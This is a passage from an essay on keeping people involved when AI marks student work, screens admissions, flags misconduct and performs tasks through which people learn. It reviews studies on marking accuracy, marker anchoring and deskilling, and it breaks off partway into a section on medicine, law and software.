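Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found even stronger compression in the marks that two versions of ChatGPT gave 50 first-year bioscience essays. Their statistical model predicted that the AI would give about 66 to an essay with a human mark of 50 and about 67 to one with a human mark of 80. Only one academic had marked each essay, so some of the disagreement may reflect human error. Newer models may do better, but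 a department would have to test them on its own essays, since results at one university did not carry over to another.

### Consistency and bias

Evidence is mixed on whether machine marking is at least consistent, as its supporters often say. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 assignments five times each, the marks hardly changed, but they used a setting that minimises random variation, which a lecturer using a commercial tool may not be able to control. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), which tested five older models on 67 Italian psychology essays, found weak consistency between repeated markings. Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026), in *Automated Grading with AI?*, report that two widely used grading tools gave considerably different grades to identical work. A lecturer can easily check her own system by submitting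 the same essay five times.

A system that marks consistently can still be biased. The combined mark from Corsi and colleagues' three models was associated with 20 of 33 measured features, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, while the human marks were associated with only five. A student who argues well in plain English might lose marks as a result. Corsi and colleagues also cite evidence that AI marks vary with a writer's gender, race and first language, which models can infer from the text, so removing names wouldn't fully solve the problem.

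Human markers are biased too. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites a large body of evidence of racial and gender bias among teachers, and a study that found inconsistent marking before and after lunch. Anonymous marking removes some of the racial and gender bias, but it would not remove the inconsistency around lunch.

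A wrong essay mark can lower a student's degree class, or pass a student who needed help. Because the error can be found only by reading the essay, a person should take part in the reasoning behind the mark.

### Whether markers follow the AI's mark

A lecturer who reads the essay after seeing the AI's mark may still give a similar one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested a related question with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's work, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave a mark. The suggestion was too harsh for some of the work, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had only one correct answer and deserved a 2.

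When a harsh suggested mark was labelled as a colleague's, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair mark. When it was labelled as an AI system's, they were 0.30 points, or 22%, further away (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.10 to 0.50). The difference was 0.20 points before adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

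This experiment compares an AI's influence with a colleague's. It doesn't measure anchoring itself, because every teacher saw a suggested mark. Even so, the teachers ended up more than a point from a mark they could have worked out from the list. Essays come with no such list, and Goulas and colleagues note that uncertainty and time pressure could make markers either defer more or judge more independently.

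If university lecturers also leave harsh AI marks uncorrected, the strongest students would lose the most. The models in Corsi and colleagues' study marked First-class work about 12 points too low, which a lecturer might mistake for high standards.

A department could measure how much an AI's scores influence its own markers by copying the design of *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024). Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 school essays on their own, then saw an AI's scores and explanations and could revise their marks. The department could also have markers reconsider some essays without seeing an AI score. Comparing the changes in marks with and without the AI's scores would show how much the AI influenced the markers. Jisc, a body that supports UK colleges and universities with technology, has been running a trial of AI marking tools, and Knowledgespeak reports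 that it identified "parallel marking" as an effective way to keep human oversight. If this means that the lecturer and the AI mark separately, the AI can't influence the lecturer's first mark, but it can still influence her final mark if she changes the first one to match the AI's.

### Feedback

When an AI system drafts comments on a practice essay, a wrong comment may lead the student to fix the wrong thing, though it doesn't directly affect his degree. A lecturer who knows the essay will spot a comment about a graph that isn't there, and the student may too. Bad advice about the argument is harder for a first-year student to recognise, since he is still learning what a good argument looks like.

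An accurate overall mark doesn't guarantee accurate feedback. Kay and colleagues found that the AI's marks differed more from the human marks on individual criteria than on the essay overall. Under one set of instructions, ChatGPT-4o marked content 16 points higher than the humans on average. For organisation, its marks on single essays ranged from 37 points below the human mark to 40 above. Such errors can cancel out in the total, so a student might get a fair mark of 62 but be told that the wrong part of the essay was weak.

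Mühlhoff and Quägwer also found that revising work according to the tools' suggestions had inconsistent effects on the grade, and that the tools tended to reward copying the suggested wording over an equally good independent revision. A student who uses such a tool between drafts may learn to accept its sentences, when a writing course should teach students to revise their own.

According to Student Voice AI (2026), a vendor that summarised the trial, Jisc recommends starting with formative feedback, which helps students improve before the work counts. This is sensible because students can question a comment while they still have time to act on it. Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* reports that Naomi Winstone, a professor of educational psychology, and her colleagues argue that tools which only produce comments turn feedback from a "process"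 into a "product". If a student needs to discuss a comment with someone, receiving more comments will not help.

For practice work, a lecturer could be on the loop, reading a sample of the comments each week, looking for repeated bad advice and answering students' questions. Comments that justify a final mark are the reasons for a decision, so whoever gave the mark should write them, or rework an AI draft until it gives their actual reasons.

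### Admission

Suppose a university receives 4,000 applications for 400 places. An AI system scores them all, and staff read the 800 with the highest scores. The system has in effect rejected the other 3,200 applicants without anyone reading their applications.

A wrongly rejected applicant may lose a year or give up on the subject. The university is unlikely to discover the mistake, because it sees only how the students it admits do. The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem. They mostly treated patients the AI had labelled as sensitive, so they learned little about what happened without treatment. An admissions officer who reads only high-scoring applications may become more confident in the scores without good evidence that they are right.

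The marking studies suggest checking whether the models' preference for certain kinds of language carries over to personal statements. If it did, an applicant with a paid editor would have an advantage over one who wrote her own, and the scores alone would not show it.

AI summaries can also shape a decision before anyone makes it. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* describes how language models summarise evaluations of trainee doctors for the committees that decide whether the trainees progress. Benjamin Kwan, a neuroradiologist who studies this use, wants a "professor-in-the-loop" and would not let a tool alone decide who passes. But a professor who reads only the summary can't know which evaluation it left out. An admissions tutor who reads only a one-paragraph digest of a ten-page application has the same problem.

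Admissions therefore needs people at more than one stage. Staff should set the criteria, because these involve value judgements, such as how much allowance to make for a weak school. Someone should also read a random sample of the low-scoring applications without seeing the scores. If readers would have shortlisted 10 out of 100, the system may be preventing about 320 people from getting a fair reading. Someone who has read the whole application should decide each case near the cut-off, and rejected applicants should be able to point out a missing or misread fact.

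### Misconduct findings

An AI detector estimates how likely it is that an AI system wrote a text. A student who is falsely accused can lose the module, or even the degree, and may find the accusation very hard to disprove.

Even a detector that rarely flags honest work can produce many false accusations. Let *q* be the share of essays that AI wrote in breach of the rules, *s* the share of those that the detector flags, and *a* the share of honest essays that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged essays that are honest is

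(1 − *q*)*a* / [(1 − *q*)*a* + *qs*]

Suppose the detector flags 80% of the AI-written essays and 2% of the honest ones (these rates are invented). If AI wrote 30 of the 300 essays, the detector flags 24 of those and about five honest ones, so roughly one flagged student in six is innocent. If AI wrote only six, the detector flags about five of those and six honest ones, so more than half of the flagged students are innocent, even though the detector is just as good as before. A misconduct panel therefore can't work out how likely it is that a particular student cheated from a supplier's claim of "98% accuracy on honest work".

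Staff usually can't check the flag by rereading the essay. They can look up a reference to see whether it was fabricated, but a smooth paragraph gives them little evidence either way. *When AI writes the doctoral thesis* notes that AI text is getting harder to tell from human scholarship. A lecturer who rereads an essay after seeing a score of 94% will probably find its fluency suspicious, even though she might have admired it before she saw the score.

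A panel member therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector, such as drafts, notes, the document's editing history and a conversation with the student. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) points out that an oral examination lets an examiner judge whether work is original. If a student can explain why she rejected an obvious counterargument, the panel has some evidence that the reasoning is hers. The panel can also misjudge the conversation, because an honest student may be nervous or have forgotten an essay from March, and a dishonest one may have studied the AI's text carefully.

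The paper also proposes that language models conduct these oral examinations. This could be useful for practice, but in a misconduct case it would leave the panel with a second AI output to approve.

What counts as misconduct depends partly on how much AI help the course allows. Once that is clear, the panel should reason through the evidence itself. At least one member should record a view of the evidence before seeing the AI detector's score, and the panel should not find against the student if that score is the only evidence.

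### What the rules reserve for people

The written rules on marking are consistent that AI shouldn't mark alone, but they are much less clear about what the person must do. Ofqual, the regulator of school and vocational qualifications in England, states that using AI as the sole means of awarding marks breaks its regulations, which require "a human based judgement to be used in marking decisions" (Ofqual, 2026). It considers AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers.

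Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* applies the rule to all the awarding body's qualifications, including work that colleges mark themselves. It relies on Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Because this includes reviewing, a tutor who approves forty AI marks might claim to be an assessor. But the definition also requires judgements against criteria, which she can hardly make without reading the work.

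For its trial, Jisc set the looser condition that "a human should retain oversight" wherever participants used AI for marking or feedback (Times Higher Education, *Retaining human oversight of AI marking 'complex', trial finds*, 2026). The universities and colleges found it difficult to decide what that person should do, and initial results suggest that the arrangement may not save academics time in the long run.

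*Principles of AI use in marking*, an Ofqual working paper (Williamson, 2026), rules out AI as the "sole" marker in most places, but in one place it rules out AI as a "sole or primary marker". A college that lets AI propose every mark and has a tutor confirm it could comply with the first wording but would break the second, even if the tutor is careful. Williamson accepts that the type and degree of human involvement needed for accountability remain an open regulatory question.

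None of these rules governs the lecturer's 300 essays, because universities award their own degrees. In the EU, the AI Act will treat a system that proposes final grades as high-risk, but it doesn't specify how closely anyone must read an essay either. A university that wants staff to read the work before deciding should therefore require this in its own regulations.

### Whether a student is owed a human reader

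One view is that a mark is an academic judgement, and that a student who has spent weeks on an essay is owed a judgement by someone who has read it. *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (2025), which Frank Morley co-wrote, supports part of this view by arguing that human examiners have more potential to be trustworthy than AI markers. However, the article compares AI with well-functioning exam-board marking, which is a higher standard than marking by a tired lecturer with a deadline.

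The opposing view is that a machine which applies the same standard to everyone, with a human appeal for anyone who objects, would be fairer than a dozen markers with different standards and would free lecturers to teach. The evidence on human disagreement and bias makes this a serious argument. Having a person read every essay doesn't answer it, because a student whose essay happens to go to the harshest marker may still be treated unfairly.

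It is doubtful that appeals can correct the machine's errors. A student who deserved 75 but got 63 may not realise anything went wrong, and one who deserved 45 but got 57 has no reason to complain. Appeals would therefore come mostly from students confident enough to challenge a mark, and would hardly ever correct one that was too high. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). FE Week reports that he nonetheless thinks AI can cut costs and increase accuracy elsewhere in the qualification system.

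In *AI-assisted marking in higher education*, 340 students chose repeatedly between marking arrangements and consistently preferred a hybrid of human and AI. But a student who chooses "hybrid" may be picturing a lecturer who reads the essay, while a university could also use the word when the lecturer only confirms the AI's mark.

**A multiple-choice quiz** is clearly better marked by machine, with a right of appeal. The academic judgement went into writing the questions and the answer key, and a person who compares 300 answer sheets with the key can only add mistakes. A person does need to check the key, because a mistake in it affects the whole class. Yeadon and colleagues found that AI models marked structured questions less accurately when given a false solution. A lecturer can look for mistakes in the key by, for example, checking whether nearly all the best students got the same question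 "wrong".

**First-year essays** are the hard case because the stakes may be modest and the marking load is heavy, but the evidence on AI marking is least favourable. The case for a human reader is stronger, at least until a department has shown that its system can tell its students' strong essays from their weak ones. AI could still help. According to the University of Cambridge, researchers suggest using it as a "second pair of eyes", so that an essay gets another look when the human and AI marks differ widely, while a person always sets the final mark.

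The department should reread an essay when the gap between the lecturer's mark and the AI's is unusual for that level of mark, rather than whenever the gap reaches ten points. The AI's marks cluster in the low 60s, so it will usually give about 63 to an essay the lecturer gave 75, whether or not she was right. Checking every ten-point gap would therefore mainly mean questioning lecturers' Firsts and fails. An AI mark of 50 for an essay she gave 62 is a better reason to reread it than an AI mark of 63 for one she gave 75.

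There is almost no argument for machine marking of a doctoral thesis. With only one thesis to mark, there is little time to save and no group of candidates who need the same standard applied on the same day. The examiners have to judge whether the work adds something new to its field, which a standard list of criteria can't settle. Kay and colleagues cite a study in which AI critiques of doctoral theses matched human assessment very poorly. The candidate also defends the thesis in person and can correct an examiner who has misunderstood it. An AI system might usefully check the references beforehand.

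### Why reviewing everything can protect less

Having staff approve every AI output, as a cautious university might, can backfire. The University of Kent blog post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* explains why, using an imagined system that sorts students' support enquiries, sets their priority and drafts replies. A member of staff sees a summary of each case and can approve, edit or refer it. With dozens of cases waiting, approving is the quickest way through the queue, and disagreeing may take several steps or a written justification.

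If most of the outputs are low-risk and correct, approving them becomes a habit. An urgent case in the same queue then gets the same few seconds of attention, while everyone else assumes the risk is under control because a person has looked. The post offers an argument and an invented example, so it doesn't show how quickly scrutiny declines. Its argument is consistent with the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited and with Mitchell and colleagues' account of approval fatigue.

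The post suggests deciding what to review by asking what happens if an output is wrong, how easily someone could spot and correct it, and who is affected. But a system can misjudge which cases are low-risk. A message headed "extension request", for example, may come from a student in serious trouble. So someone should read a random sample of the routine cases in full, even if nobody approves each one.

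The lecturer with 12 hours for 300 essays faces a harder version of this problem. She can gain some time for the essays if she stops approving quiz results and formatting, but checking only the lowest and borderline marks could miss the worst errors. If the system gives both weak and strong essays marks near 60, those errors are in the middle of the list, where the marks look ordinary. Reading 48 randomly chosen essays would show her whether this is happening in her class. If it is, the department needs to find more markers or move the deadline, because whichever 48 essays she reads, errors in the other 252 will remain uncorrected.

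## Tasks kept for people because doing them teaches

The lecturer can tell an original argument from a misreading in whichever 48 essays she reads because she has marked thousands before. A colleague who starts this autumn and only approves draft marks will not gain that experience, yet in ten years the department may need him to judge whether the marking system still works.

Some tasks are worth doing by hand because, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, doing them builds the competence people later need to review such work. The quality of the output may hardly matter. A first-year essay on the causes of the First World War is of little use to anyone else, and ChatGPT could write a better one, but the student learns from writing it.

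This reason for keeping a task applies only while the person doing it still learns from it. A student who has formatted 20 bibliographies will learn little from the next one.

### Losing a skill, never gaining it and no longer needing it

Suppose a taxi driver knew every street in her city, then followed a satnav for ten years and forgot most of them. Losing a skill through lack of practice is called deskilling. A driver who started last year with a satnav hasn't been deskilled, because he never learned the streets. Neither driver can start an engine with a crank handle, but they don't need to, because cars no longer have one.

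People often call all three of these deskilling, but they require different responses. The older driver could probably recover her knowledge with some practice, while the younger one would need to learn it from scratch. Teaching either of them to use a crank handle would waste their time. Identifying a lost skill also requires different evidence from identifying one that was never gained. Researchers can detect a lost skill by testing the same people before and after they start using AI, but to find out whether newcomers are failing to gain a skill, they need a comparison group that learned without AI.

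### Maths practice with two chatbots

In the best-known experiment on newcomers, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots to pupils practising maths at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand pupils took part, and the results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design: in each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on a set of problems, then took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

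The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had an open chatbot, which worked much like ChatGPT and would give the answer if asked. The rest had a restricted chatbot, whose prompt included the correct solution, common pupil mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

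The scores below are out of 100. For classes with a chatbot, the score is the average for classes without one plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Restricted chatbot | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the open chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice and 17% worse in the exam. Those with the restricted chatbot did 127% better in practice, but no better or worse in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were learning much faster than usual.

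When the researchers repeatedly asked the open chatbot for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues concluded from the pattern of errors and the pupils' messages that misleading answers were not the main cause. Pupils had used the chatbot as a "crutch", and their most common message was "What is the answer?" They also had a reason to ask, since the practice problems counted towards their final grades.

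Unlike the open chatbot, the restricted one both had the correct solutions and withheld them, so the experiment can't show exactly how much of the difference in results came from the hints. Pupils also took the test straight after practice, so the experiment doesn't show what they remembered a month later.

### Developers learning a new library

Adults learning at work may have more reason than schoolchildren to understand what they are doing. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers who used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full, correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

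The developers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it, a statistically significant difference. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is probably how they learned.

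The developers with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. However, all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
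|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

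The developers who asked for explanations or worked through the concepts did about as well as those without AI. This doesn't show that asking better questions would have helped the others, because the developers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is an average of two people.

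The experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) have the same difficulty. In two of them, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and those who had it then lost access without warning. In the larger of the two, with 585 people analysed, those given the AI solved 71% of the last three problems and the others solved 77%. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the group without it. Choosing not to use the AI is unlikely to have taught them more than not having it, so some of these differences must reflect which people chose each approach.

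The six-point difference between the randomly assigned groups does not have this problem, but it is small, and the participants had no stake in getting the answers right.

### When AI helped students learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall effect. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

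The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the Turkish pupils. A student who wants to know how gene editing works can learn from a good explanation, and 57% of the students allowed to use AI asked it to explain concepts. A pupil practising combinatorics has usually heard the explanation already and needs to work through problems, which the chatbot could do for him. Contractor and Reyes see a similar pattern in 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but the losses often came where AI could do the practice for the learner.

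In their own experiment, students who mostly had AI write for them produced much better essays with it, by 0.54 standard deviations. When they wrote without it a week later, they had kept almost none of that gain. A lecturer marking the first essays would have given top marks to some of the students who had learned least about writing. The overall benefit was also close to zero for students with the lowest previous grades, who might seem to need a tutor most.

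The test had only five questions, and students in the AI group were more likely to break its rules. Contractor and Reyes calculate that cheating could explain up to about a third of the immediate gain. Even so, the result counts against any general rule that students learn less with AI. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a pooled analysis of studies, found no significant differences between disciplines or types of learning task, so a university can't prevent harm simply by banning AI in certain subjects and has to look at which part of the work students hand over.

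### Colonoscopies without the AI

These experiments lasted minutes or hours and involved people who were still learning. The most widely discussed study of experts losing a skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), which examined doctors in Poland who inspect the bowel with a camera. They search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI system can point out suspicious spots on the video as they work.

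*Augmentation or erosion* reports a comparison of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced an AI system. The 19 experienced doctors who did these 1,443 examinations found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them before the system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

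The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else could have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or detection may vary with the season. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. According to The Hospitalist, detection fell in all four centres, which makes a purely local cause less likely, but the size of the fall varied greatly.

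Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost a skill. A doctor who expects software to point out growths may search less actively without it, although she could still see them if she tried. The paper's conclusion, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, refers to a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour". A reminder at the start of an unassisted examination might help if the problem is attention, but if the doctors have become worse at recognising adenomas, they need practice.

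In a Japanese-led study with contrary results, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one centre for three years after it installed an AI system in half of its endoscopy units. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, reports that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved, including when they worked without AI, while those who found fewer neither improved nor got worse. But the research team included developers of the system. The study also excluded examinations by novices, so it can't show whether beginners would learn to spot adenomas while the software points them out.

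*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the research on deskilling inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss. The Polish result therefore gives hospitals good reason to monitor their doctors' unassisted detection rates, as Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves advise, but it is weak evidence that those rates will fall.

### How universities specify a student's reasoning

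A university that accepts this evidence has to say which parts of the work students must do themselves, and then check that they did them. The University of Sydney divides assessment into two lanes. In the secured lane, staff supervise students and control any use of AI so that the university can verify what each student can do. In the open lane, students may use AI, and the assessment is meant to help them learn, including how to work with AI.

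In a history course, the secured task might be an hour in a supervised room with a document the student has never seen, and the open task might be a three-week essay written with any tools he likes. The secured task tests whether he can interpret a source unaided, but not whether he can sustain an argument over several weeks of research. The essay could test that, but the lecturer doesn't know whether the argument is the student's own.

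In an **oral defence**, a lecturer can let a student use AI for an essay, then ask him in person why he rejected the strongest rival interpretation and what evidence would change his mind. These questions resemble the working tests for a reasoning role, since he has to give reasons without the system's output and respond to a change in the evidence. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Kannam and colleagues in which interviewing students about their code and discussing it with them helped them learn. The main obstacle is time, since ten minutes each for 300 students comes to 50 hours. The lecturer could interview 30 students chosen at random, which might encourage everyone to prepare, but she would have no direct evidence about the other 270.

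**A scale of permitted use** sets how much AI help students may use on a task, for example none, help with planning, help with editing, or unrestricted help. This is clearer than telling them to use AI "responsibly". But a scale based on stages of writing can leave the reasoning unprotected. A student allowed to use AI "only for planning" might have it choose the question, the interpretation and the evidence, then write up its plan in his own words. An instruction such as "choose the interpretation yourself, and be ready to defend it against one you rejected" would protect more of the thinking, even if AI edited every sentence.

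**A record of process**, such as drafts, notes or chat logs, can show how a student worked. Contractor and Reyes used chat logs to separate students who had AI explain things from those who had it write for them. But records can also mislead. In Shen and Tamkin's recordings, the two developers who scored 86% looked nearly the same as those who had AI write everything, because both groups pasted in its code. Only the two developers' follow-up questions distinguished them. Participants in both studies were not graded on their process. Once marks depend on a chat log, students can add a few thoughtful questions to it or have AI write them.

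### Bans that nobody can enforce

A common objection to rules like these is that staff can't measure anything with a ban they can't enforce. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's main experiment, 35% of the developers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after more explicit warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings, and found no cheating of this kind. In Contractor and Reyes's supervised sessions, students who weren't allowed AI hardly used it.

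Paid online participants may care less about rules than students who could lose a degree, but students also have more to gain by cheating. The pilots still show that a stern warning is a poor substitute for supervision.

Secret AI use makes a comparison between groups less accurate, but the comparison is still informative. If the true gap between people who learn with and without AI is 17 points, and a quarter of the second group secretly use AI and score like the first, the measured gap would be about 13 points. An individual student's grade, however, measures almost nothing if the student could have secretly used AI. A lecturer who gives a take-home essay a 68 can't tell whether the student understood the material or broke the rule, and an honest student who gets a 60 can fairly complain. A rule that permits help with planning but not drafting is just as hard to enforce as a complete ban.

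This supports banning AI only in work that staff can supervise. Staff can still advise students not to use AI on unsupervised tasks, but the university shouldn't certify a student's ability on the assumption that he followed that advice. It could also reduce the temptation to use AI by giving few or no marks for practice, since the Turkish pupils earned credit for answers that a chatbot could supply.

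Asking students whether they have learned is not a reliable test. Students with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the restricted one wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

### Junior staff

A junior auditor used to spend two years matching invoices to bank statements. It was dull work, but after a few thousand invoices she would notice one that looked wrong before she could say why. If an AI system now matches the invoices and passes the exceptions to a senior colleague, the firm finishes faster, but she no longer sees the ordinary invoices. When the senior colleague retires, the firm will need someone else who can judge the exceptions.

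Routine tasks are often the easiest to automate and the safest to give to beginners, so the tasks suited to beginners tend to disappear first. Shen and Tamkin point out that AI often speeds up less experienced workers the most, although they are also the people who should be learning skills fastest. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users of AI agents may never develop the foundations they need to become experts in the tasks they delegate.

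The loss may not show up in the firm's figures. A firm may see that its juniors now close twice as many files without knowing whether any of them could close one alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly capture people applying skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure how new skills form, but only on a small scale. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in how different cohorts of programmers practise, consistent with greater use of AI, but its field data can't show that AI caused the shift or made anyone less skilled.

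Some workers do learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which it helped customer-support agents learn their job. But Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. What the tool gives a junior affects how much they learn. In *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), developers valued AI for expanding their skills quickly, but felt that using it just to get a new technology working could leave them with a superficial understanding.

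Firms also have a financial reason to neglect the problem. A firm that pays juniors to do work a machine could do may lose them to a competitor once they are skilled. Universities and professional bodies are better placed to require some unaided practice, because they can require it of everyone.

### Remedies at work

**AI-free rotations** are periods when people work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues call on organisations to keep overseers attentive by rotating them, and to adopt processes that preserve their skills. Similarly, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the US aviation regulator recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so that they could still fly safely when it failed.

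The colonoscopy studies don't show how much unaided work is enough. In the three-year study, doctors kept practising in rooms without AI and results stayed stable. But the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they also did hundreds of unassisted examinations after the AI arrived, so unaided practice may not explain the stable results. A hospital that tries rotations should measure unaided performance instead of assuming that a week without AI each term will maintain it. A trainee's unaided period probably needs to come early and last longer, because she is building the skill for the first time.

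**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** lets a learner examine her own mistakes. The junior auditor could mark the invoices she considers suspicious, compare her list with the system's, and look up every difference. This takes less time than a rotation and gives her feedback on each case. A supervisor could discourage hasty guesses by asking for a one-sentence reason with each decision. A complete beginner may have no basis for a first answer and might learn more from hints like the restricted chatbot's.

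The developers who resolved their own errors scored better than those who had AI fix them, which gives this remedy some indirect support. But none of the learning experiments compared people who answered before seeing the AI's solution with people who saw it first.

**A case library with known errors** trains people to review AI work. It contains past cases with the AI's answers, some of them wrong, and notes on what a careful reviewer should have noticed. A new marker could go through 40 essays with draft marks, try to find the six marks that are badly wrong, and learn at once which ones she missed. No student is waiting for the result. Bainbridge's objection to adding failures to a live system doesn't apply, because nobody has to trust the library's answers.

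A library can mislead a marker if its errors are too frequent or too old. If she finds six bad marks in 40, she may expect the same in November, when the real figure is two in 300. She may also learn to look for the errors typical of last year's system. Someone therefore has to keep adding errors that reviewers have found in the current system. A library is also a poor way to learn marking from scratch, because she would always start from somebody else's mark.

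### The calculator analogy

Many people reply that teachers once worried about calculators too. Pupils stopped doing long division with large numbers, and some got worse at it, but mathematics did not collapse. On this view, writing a first draft or debugging a program is becoming like long division, and the university is teaching an obsolete skill.

The analogy is right about some skills. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because developers can easily fix syntax errors with a search or an AI query. They expect remembering syntax to matter less in future. Similarly, a historian who can't format a bibliography by hand has lost nothing important.

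Comparing AI to a calculator works badly for some skills. A calculator multiplies reliably, but the person using it has to know that the problem calls for multiplication. An AI system can read the problem, choose the method, interpret the result and write the conclusion, so a student can hand over the judgement along with the arithmetic. A student who asks it whether a source is trustworthy and what the source implies may not practise any of the reasoning the course is meant to teach.

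If AI became as reliable at interpretation as calculators are at sums, as defenders of the analogy can argue it will, the case for training people to catch errors would be weaker. But students would not learn more from copied answers. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, the AI already had the correct solution to every problem, and people still did worse without it afterwards. Greater reliability also wouldn't remove the need for people who can decide what a mark should reward, since accuracy alone doesn't settle that.

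Schools that allow calculators usually teach children to add and multiply first. The calculator analogy therefore better supports introducing AI after students have learned enough to judge its answers than giving them open access from the first week. Fractions are a good example because, as Liu and colleagues note, pupils who struggle with them tend to struggle with later mathematics. A child who skips dividing fractions on paper may find algebra harder, even though they may never need to do it as an adult.

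A department can apply this to its own course by asking what each skill is for. Students can safely leave a skill to AI if no later skill builds on it, nobody needs it to check the system, and the work could wait if the system failed. They can leave formatting references to AI, for example, but not deciding whether a source supports a claim, because the rest of a history degree depends on that skill and anyone who reviews AI writing about the past will need it.

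## Medicine, law and software: how the work is divided

Most of the doctors, lawyers and programmers who review AI output today learned their work without AI, but they still miss some kinds of error far more often than others. Listing a workflow's tasks in order helps to show where each kind of error enters and who, if anyone, could notice it.

### Reading a scan

A doctor decides what question a scan should answer, a radiographer takes the scan, and software marks suspicious areas. A radiologist then reads the image and writes a report, and the treating doctor decides with the patient what to do next. Wrong suggestions from the software do harm when the radiologist reads the image, and they misled even experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

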